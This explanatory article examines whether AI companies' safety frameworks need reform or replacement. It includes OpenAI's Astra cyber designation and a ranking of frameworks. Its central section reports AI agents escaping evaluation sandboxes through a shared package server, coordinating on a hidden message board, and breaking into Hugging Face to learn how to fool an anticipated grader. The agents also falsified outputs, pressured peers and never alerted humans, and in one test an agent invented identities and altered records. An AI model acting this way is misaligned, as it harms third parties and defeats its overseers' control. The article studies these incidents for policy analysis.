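# Does AI safety need a fundamental rethink? Whether company safety frameworks can be reformed or must be replaced

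## What are company safety frameworks, and what would count as a fundamental rethink?

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI systems states which dangers it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes the document, applies it to its own models and revises it when it sees fit. These frameworks cover frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of data and discover much of what they can do only by testing them. Nobody can yet predict precisely how skilled a model will be at writing malicious software, for example, before it is built. A developer therefore has to plan for dangers it may discover only after spending most of the money.

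*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes to an AI catastrophe. A model could give malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or it could escape its developers' control, acquire resources and copy itself. The paper defines a catastrophe as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

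Since 2023, the leading companies have managed these dangers mainly through their own frameworks. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and calls to change the whole approach grew much stronger. The phrase "fundamental rethink" doesn't come from any one person, and its supporters want quite different changes.

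### Three companies and a summit

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It worked on the text with METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, and METR published a more general proposal later that month. By September 2024, OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind had its Frontier Safety Framework. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) named the three companies as the industry leaders with relatively detailed policies of this type.

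The three frameworks have similar structures but use different terms. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for help with engineering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for autonomous AI research. OpenAI's thresholds cover biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and commits to sharing information with "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches one. All three frameworks change over time. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic removed its policy's pledge to pause development.

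Governments promoted the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments (*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, 2025). The number of signatories later reached twenty, including Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax. They promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and to set thresholds in advance beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". By Zhang and colleagues' count, twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and eight of the twenty signatories had not.

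The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most such risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. California and New York, for example, have passed laws requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### The if-then commitment

All these documents rest on one conditional promise, known as an if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gave its general form: once a model has a dangerous capability X, the company must already have matching protections Y in place, and it will delay deployment if necessary.

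In 2024 experts disagreed sharply about whether catastrophic AI was near or even possible, and they still do. The conditional form was politically useful because people on both sides can agree on what a company ought to do if a model could walk a novice through making a pathogen. Sceptics give up little by signing, because they expect the condition won't be met for a long time. Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary adoption would serve as a prototype for later regulation, as Zhang and colleagues note.

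In practice a developer works through the promise in five steps.

A safety framework first describes a path from the model to serious harm, such as a criminal group using the model to plan a chemical attack. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that path becomes realistic. The threshold is a description in words, so somebody has to decide later whether test results meet it. Some frameworks add an early warning below the threshold. A template that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 has "yellow lines", where extra care begins, and "red lines", where a developer may have to restrict further development or release.

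The next step is evaluation, which tests what the model can do or tends to do. Developers use banks of expert questions, long practical tasks that the model must carry out with tools, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than with the tools they already have. The results are often ambiguous, and companies have tended to take precautions when in doubt. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant weapons threshold, so it switched on the stronger protections. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability before release.

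If the model has reached the threshold, or may have, the developer must put the matching safeguards in place. These include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, limits on who may use it, and stronger security against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model to everyone, release it with restrictions, keep it for internal deployment (use in the company's own work), or hold it back.

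### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went through all of this publicly in the summer of 2026. Its Preparedness Framework is a 29-page document with a rating system for risks, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). The two relevant cybersecurity ratings are High and, above it, Critical. OpenAI had released its first High-rated model in February.

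The named danger was severe harm through cyberattacks. A model meets the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

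On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of internal tests it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached it, and Astra became the first model the company designated Critical.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because answers to a public test may appear in a model's training data, OpenAI also assembled a new set of 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the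 browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it chained several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but the announcement describes only a handful. OpenAI based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole rather than on any single score.

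For the safeguards, OpenAI distinguished two ways such a model could do harm. A malicious user could direct it to, or it could do harm without a malicious user through misalignment, meaning that it pursues ends or uses means its developers did not intend.

To counter malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added automatic classifiers that look for abuse, and applied stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. In its tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To counter misalignment, OpenAI used further training and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task midway. It also ran a simulation, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, to test whether models given very hard or impossible tasks would cheat by attacking the surrounding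 security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. All these figures are OpenAI's own, and the simulation did not include the safeguards that protect normal use.

A misaligned model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it, so OpenAI's measures also covered development. After the July incident, it paused certain frontier training for two weeks. It kept its large frontier training run on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training.

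OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and cleared Astra for release with its most advanced cyber abilities held back. A small group of testers would get those abilities first, then members of Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work. Everyone else would get a version with stricter safeguards, and OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The rollout began two days later.

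OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the test results against it, decided how much protection was enough and approved the release. Outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, took part but had no vote.

### Reform or replacement

Several critics object to this concentration of roles. In September 2026 three experts told Politico that the developers' approach needed a complete overhaul, according to a summary of the interviews by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. They were the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Imogen Stead of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Andrew Strait, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute. They wanted agents tested in large numbers instead of one at a time, and controls closer to those of the nuclear industry. They said progress depends on companies, governments and international bodies first agreeing on how to test AI systems. Russell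 has also argued, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, that companies will not make AI safe enough without regulation.

"Overhaul" can mean almost anything, so it helps to ask four plain questions of any proposal.

At present, each company mostly sets its own safety standard. A group of companies could instead agree on one, or a legislature or regulator could impose it. A government standard could leave the engineering to companies. An article in the National Law Review suggests that regulators name conduct that must not occur, such as a system escaping its permitted environment, and have each firm show how it prevents that.

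Outside testers already examine many models, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing depends on companies working voluntarily with third parties. An inspector with a legal right of entry could check compliance without the developer's consent.

In the Astra case, OpenAI itself decided to pause training and restarted it when its own conditions were met. The alternative is a body that can halt a training run or a release against the company's wishes.

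Assessors may examine one finished model, a training run still in progress, or a whole organisation, including its security, staff and habits. Policy Gradients' *Control Failure* argues that rules tied to release will miss the harm models can do while a company uses them internally.

Reform keeps the company's framework as the main instrument and changes its content or adds checks on it. Replacement transfers the power to set the standard, judge compliance or stop work to a body outside the company. Either approach can widen what is assessed, since a company can decide to examine its own training runs without giving up any authority. The main proposals compare on these questions as follows.

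| Candidate change | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can order a stop | Object of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair by the companies | The company | The company and testers it invites | The company | Models, training runs and internal use |
| Embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access) | The company | The evaluators | The company | Models, training and working practice |
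| Laws that require a framework | The company, within legal minimums | The state | The company; the state can fine it | The framework and whether the company follows it |
| Licensed verifiers, industry regulators or insurers | The outside body or the law behind it | The outside body | Depends on the design | Models and the organisation |
| Binding standards set by the state | The state | The state or its appointed assessors | The state | Whatever the law names |
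| New research priorities | No change | No change | No change | Groups of agents as well as single models |
| A slower pace | Companies jointly, or governments | Outside evaluators or governments | Whoever made the agreement | Development across the industry |

Laws that require a framework fall on the border between reform and a fundamental rethink. California's Senate Bill 53 looks like reform because it lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards. But a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, so some of the power to judge compliance has moved outside the company.

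Some proposals fit several rows. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators inside the companies, common safety minimums among the large developers, and international coordination, as the Hungarian newspaper Népszava reported in *Zuckerberg nemet mondott az AI-fékre, de egyre többen tartanak a végső katasztrófától*. The evaluators alone would be a reform, but with common minimums, each company would no longer set its standard entirely by itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took the opposite position, arguing that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to be careful and that each should decide for itself when to hold back a model.

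## What went wrong in 2026, and was it bad engineering or a failed approach?

Whether the Hugging Face break-in justifies a fundamental rethink depends on its cause. If OpenAI built a weak test environment, it can build a stronger one and keep its framework. But if its models tend to look for ways around any limits placed on them, the problem is more fundamental, because every framework relies on testing such models before anyone knows how dangerous they are.

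Most of the detailed evidence comes from two documents dated 26 August 2026, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is a study of the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation. Its investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed the questions with them in advance and could redact anything not already public. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read, so they handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on that same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them, so their counts are best treated as estimates.

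### The test and its missing safeguards

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent a target program and one specified flaw in it. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The agents' instructions were to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail.

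Some of the tasks have no solution. OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which became widely available on 9 July, during the test.

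OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work to measure the most its models could do. The agents also ran without the instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial models to stay within bounds, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI already monitored some models' written reasoning for misconduct, but it had focused on internal coding work rather than research runs like these.

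The remaining safeguard was containment. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with no direct route to the internet or to other agents. But agents need to install software, so OpenAI let all of them use one internal package server, and they got out through it.

### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began during ordinary training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept trying for a long time and eventually made a failed attempt to break out through the package server.

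On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't open, so it left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had the file. Other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own, and the server became a message board. The agents didn't need to hack anything, because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access around the same time.

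On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' traffic grew until the server crashed late on 4 July.

The crash led OpenAI to discover the takeover. It rebuilt the server, removed the shared login and blocked the flaws that the agents had used. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents were on the internet again.

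Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from this history that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes the same criticism.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board through a server feature that the repairs had left open. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

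The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym research paper, and they inferred from it that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found its flag the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the grader they expected, and they targeted Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how that grader worked.

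On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that people had left exposed online, and it shared them on the board. The next day, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one part of those systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

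Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch a day later, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own infrastructure, OpenAI began a separate investigation and found some Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI reported them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

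### The other incidents

Other cases came to light in the same months. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Press Trust of India described a later OpenAI case in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident.

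| Date in 2026 | Developer of the models | Setting | Consequence | Who discovered or disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Misconfigured evaluations | Models breached three organisations; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic disclosed it |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Cyber evaluations | Agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI's security monitoring |
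| 25–28 July | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI's cyber evaluation | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs; the attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm | AISI's network monitoring |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training run | An agent got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot | OpenAI disclosed it and stopped the run |

In the AISI case, one agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade the real maintainer of a software project to accept it, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. When people questioned its actions, it altered earlier records and considered carrying on under another identity, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reported. The maintainer rejected the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes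 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that isn't a failure rate for products people use, because AISI was trying to find out what the models could do at their most dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as "deliberately permissive", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI also hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet, although OpenAI says its model's two actions broke limits in the test prompt.

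The sample is also unsuitable for calculating an average. The 122 runs covered seven models but only two hacking challenges. Mythos 5 accounted for nearly all the bad conduct, so the 8% figure understates the problem for that model and overstates it for most of the seven. Repeated attempts at two challenges are also very weak evidence of how a model handles the millions of ordinary things people ask it to do. Estimating a product's failure rate would require a representative sample of real use, with the product's normal safeguards running.

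The number does show that this behaviour can happen without anyone asking for it. AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour but was still surprised by what the agents did, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

### The case for bad engineering

Many security specialists saw the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security failure. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS suspected a control failure in OpenAI's testing lab and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again.

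Klonick (2026), a law professor writing for Lawfare, developed this view into an argument about regulation in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. She thinks OpenAI's account of the incident doubled as an advertisement, because a model that breaks into a real company by accident seems very powerful. She worries that legislators who accept this picture will choose the wrong remedies, such as a "kill switch" for rogue models. She argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another company to harm, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. She wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for internal testing, none of which depends on believing that models are about to go rogue.

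Two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI reach a similar diagnosis in a Breakthrough Journal essay. They argue that OpenAI rewarded cheating during training and then gave the agents impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox. They compare such tests to test flights, in which engineers push prototype aircraft to extremes to learn where they fail.

The case for bad engineering looks strong when the incidents are taken one by one. If OpenAI had given each agent its own package server, or none, the agents would have lost their main place to communicate. OpenAI has since removed the server from that research environment. Removing the unsolved tasks would also have helped, since they made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team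 more than a day before the breach, though Wijk and colleagues had no remit to check this. Anthropic's three breaches happened in tests that it had misconfigured, and AISI's agents could reach real people only because AISI had given them open internet access.

The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse than any of these, and a better sandbox would not have fixed it. OpenAI's staff had an alert, knew which evaluation had caused it and knew that the agents were using the server to communicate, but they let it run.

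Klonick's closing image, that someone left the door open, is less accurate. She wrote in July, before the detailed reports appeared. The image fits the shared login, but the agents also found previously unknown flaws in a commercial product and used them to get out. To plan for flaws that nobody has found, a company has to assume that any single barrier may fail. OpenAI now says it should build on that assumption.

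### The case for misaligned models

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that the attack did real harm even though no human had directed the agents or intended it. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, he called the attack "clear evidence that society currently doesn't know how to build them fully safely". Peter Wallich, formerly of AISI, saw the attack as the misalignment that researchers had been warning about for years.

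OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but transcripts that came out in August show that, in their written reasoning, many agents described the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One noted that it had permission to attack only the test server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was part of the assignment. This evidence is hard to reconcile with Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the models may not have considered what they were doing cheating.

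OpenAI had said which flaw the agents were allowed to use, and the limit appeared in the agents' own reasoning, but hundreds of them went past it. That is enough to call their behavior misaligned without settling whether a model really knows or wants anything. The Breakthrough Journal article calls "misalignment" incoherent because people apply the word both to models that obey harmful instructions and to models that disobey good ones. That may be a fair complaint about how people use the word, but it doesn't undermine the charge in this case.

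Some agents showed restraint. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, saying it would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered doing so, and some of those saw no easy way to do it.

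Some agents also falsified commands or outputs, which investigators found in about 7% of the transcripts, all apparently small trials. The agents reasoned about deceiving the automated grader, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were interested in deceiving people. This is only partly reassuring, because a technique for falsifying a transcript would work equally well against a human reader.

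### What a test of one agent would miss

The attack supports the call from Stuart Russell and others to test agents in large numbers. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. One agent found the logins and, the next day, a way to read files it should not have seen. Another reproduced that method and posted it on the board, and a third managed to run its own commands and then helped coordinate the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

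Part of the reason is that some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the others. An agent about to finish its task might agree to a risky experiment that would probably make it fail, because the result could be useful to the group. Some agents recruited others and pressured those that hesitated. In a test with a single agent, there are no others to help or recruit, and the agent can't cite "peers doing it" as a reason to carry on, as one agent did.

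Still, a single-agent test could have given a warning. The agent with the spreadsheet on 8 May was working alone when it tried to break out. A developer could have seen from that case that the model would attack its surroundings when it got stuck, but not how far hundreds of such agents would get together. It is also uncertain how much the cooperation helped, since the agents never found a general way to fool the grader and their coordination sometimes collapsed into conflict.

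### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that the training had rewarded similar conduct. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and received full credit. This training method, reinforcement learning, strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so the agent became more likely to do it again. AI researchers call this behaviour reward hacking.

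OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. It also says the research agents in the July attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet were open to them. The model may therefore have learned to look for other gaps because this one was not closed in May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company had concluded that alignment failed as much as security did.

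All of this is OpenAI's account, because METR's investigation did not cover training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators should be able to trace misconduct to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies would work. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

A badly designed reward is in a sense an engineering mistake, but "ordinary engineering failure" usually means that the company neglected something its competitors know how to do. OpenAI says reward hacking appears in all current frontier language models and that it can't guarantee a fair, solvable task every time across training runs of this size. The Next Web noted that AISI had recently reported cheating by every frontier model it tested for it. A company can isolate a server right away, but nobody has yet shown how to train a very persistent model that reliably stops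 when the permitted methods run out.

### What came back after the repairs

The engineering view predicts that competent repairs will end the problem. Three episodes bear on this, and they are not equally good evidence.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July failed almost at once, when agents found another flaw in the rebuilt server and another way to leave messages. But a defender of the engineering view can fairly call the repairs rushed, since OpenAI had patched the particular holes it knew about, overlooked the message board and restarted within two days.

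On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. A thorough clean-up would also have prevented this, but OpenAI could hardly have done one by then because it did not yet know about the July attack. The episode still shows that the problem was not limited to one unusual research model.

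The incident of 20 September is the hardest to explain as bad engineering. OpenAI had already published its analysis and announced several layers of new protection, but an agent in training still got past a network filter. The repairs had not removed the tendency to look for a way out. The damage was slight, however. The agent queried a chatbot and OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training and testing with tools for its most capable models. Detection and response had improved greatly since July, when 700 agents attacked another company for days without OpenAI noticing.

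### Why it matters that all this happened in testing

According to the Breakthrough Journal article, every high-profile incident has happened in a setting designed to test models' limits, and there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. The article is right that these incidents are weak evidence of how a chatbot on someone's phone behaves. After the attack, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym with the software and instructions used in its commercial products, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

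That result is good news for customers but less comforting for OpenAI's researchers. It suggests that much of the restraint comes from safeguards around the model, and can disappear when the company removes them, as it routinely does to measure what a model can do. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring for tens of thousands of agents than for one. If 700 agents would misbehave without the safeguards, about seven would still misbehave with them. That estimate crudely assumes that each agent acts independently, which the July agents did not.

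The claim that the settings were designed to test the models' limits is also not quite true. The first known attempt to break out came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet, a very ordinary task. The September incident happened in training too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied about 5% of the attackers, went on general release the same week, with its safeguards restored.

The comparison with test flights has a similar weakness. A manufacturer flies a prototype where a crash is unlikely to hurt bystanders, but this test harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it. AI developers also train and evaluate their newest and most capable models continuously, not just in occasional trials, and often with fewer safeguards than their customers get.

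On this evidence, the agents kept looking for a way to reach Hugging Face because they were misaligned, and they got there because of bad engineering. Better containment and a quicker response would very probably have prevented the July attack, but OpenAI would still have had a model that treats a blocked path as something to get around. A company that depends on containment alone would have to find every flaw in it before thousands of agents do.

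The most damaging fact for the frameworks is that an evaluation, the first step in an if-then commitment, caused the harm. OpenAI never meant to release the model involved, so no release decision would have caught the failure. When the alert came on 27 June, OpenAI had no agreed rule for how serious an agent's misconduct had to be before somebody must stop a run, and it started writing one only after the attack. Until then, the decision was up to whoever was on call, and nobody outside the company knew there was a decision to make.

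## How do the frameworks compare with risk management in other dangerous fields?

Nuclear operators, airlines and banks have had decades to learn how to manage systems that can fail disastrously. They set limits on the risk they will accept, name the people responsible for managing it and have auditors check their work. AI companies use much of the same vocabulary in their safety frameworks but have adopted far fewer of these practices.

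The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, taken from an earlier proposal that adapts methods from nuclear power, aviation and finance to AI. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, measuring risks and deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risks, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them).

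A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the practice, 50% for a decent but incomplete treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. A commitment worded "we may consider" earns less than one worded "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a vague sentence deserves 25% or 50%, but the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

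### Low scores and what lies behind them

Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low, but Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard and don't claim that any company could reach 100% today. As a fairer target, they calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

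Companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The room for improvement is greatest in governance, where the median score is 20% and a company with all the best existing practices would score 75%. No company has all of them. G42, a company that works with the government of the United Arab Emirates, has a committee of managers for AI risk. Microsoft names senior executives who are responsible for particular risks. OpenAI has a board committee on safety, and its board can reverse management's decisions.

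Independent oversight is especially scarce. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic also promised outside reviews roughly once a year, but these would check only whether it had followed its procedures, so it could pass even if its safeguards didn't work.

Companies also leave themselves a lot of discretion. Many promise to pause development only "as appropriate", and some measure their own risk against their competitors'. Meta, for example, applied its threshold only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model would not meet the threshold if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one. When companies measure risk this way, one company lowering its standards can lower them for the others too.

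Some commitments became weaker without a clear explanation. Google DeepMind set a threshold for AI research at roughly twice the 2020–2024 pace of progress. It later replaced this with a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", which is much harder to check. xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework. Such changes can reflect honest learning, but outsiders can't tell whether they do unless the company gives its reasons.

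The most serious gaps are in the basics. A risk tolerance is how much harm a company will accept and with what probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve had one in this form. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company committed to a proper process for finding new kinds of danger, either. OpenAI had promised one in its 2023 framework but later dropped it.

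The companies' safeguards were weakest against loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes. The median score for these safeguards was 6%, and the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face the following summer exposed this weakness.

### How much the scores can tell us

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so the scores could be too high for a company that ignores its framework and too low for one that manages its risks well but publishes very little. They also checked only whether a practice was present, not how good it was, so a company could score well even with a threshold set far too high.

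OpenAI came second with 33%, and scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews test results and advises management. But in June 2026 its on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert about the agents. One incident can't show whether the scores predict conduct, especially since companies with stronger models have more chances for this kind of accident. Still, it is a good reason not to conclude that OpenAI is twice as safe as NVIDIA, which scored 16%.

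Two smaller cautions apply to the ranking. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score of 34% is for a May 2025 version of its framework, before a revision removed the company's pledge to pause.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. It used 37 indicators in six areas, from safety benchmarks to the treatment of whistleblowers, and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

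| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Index grade for safety framework | Overall index grade (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not scored | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
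| DeepSeek | Not scored | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not scored | F | F (0.33) |

The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in its text, so the numerical score deserves more attention than the letter grade. The leaders' scores had barely changed since the institute's December edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), which gave Anthropic 2.67. xAI's score had fallen from 1.17 to 0.65.

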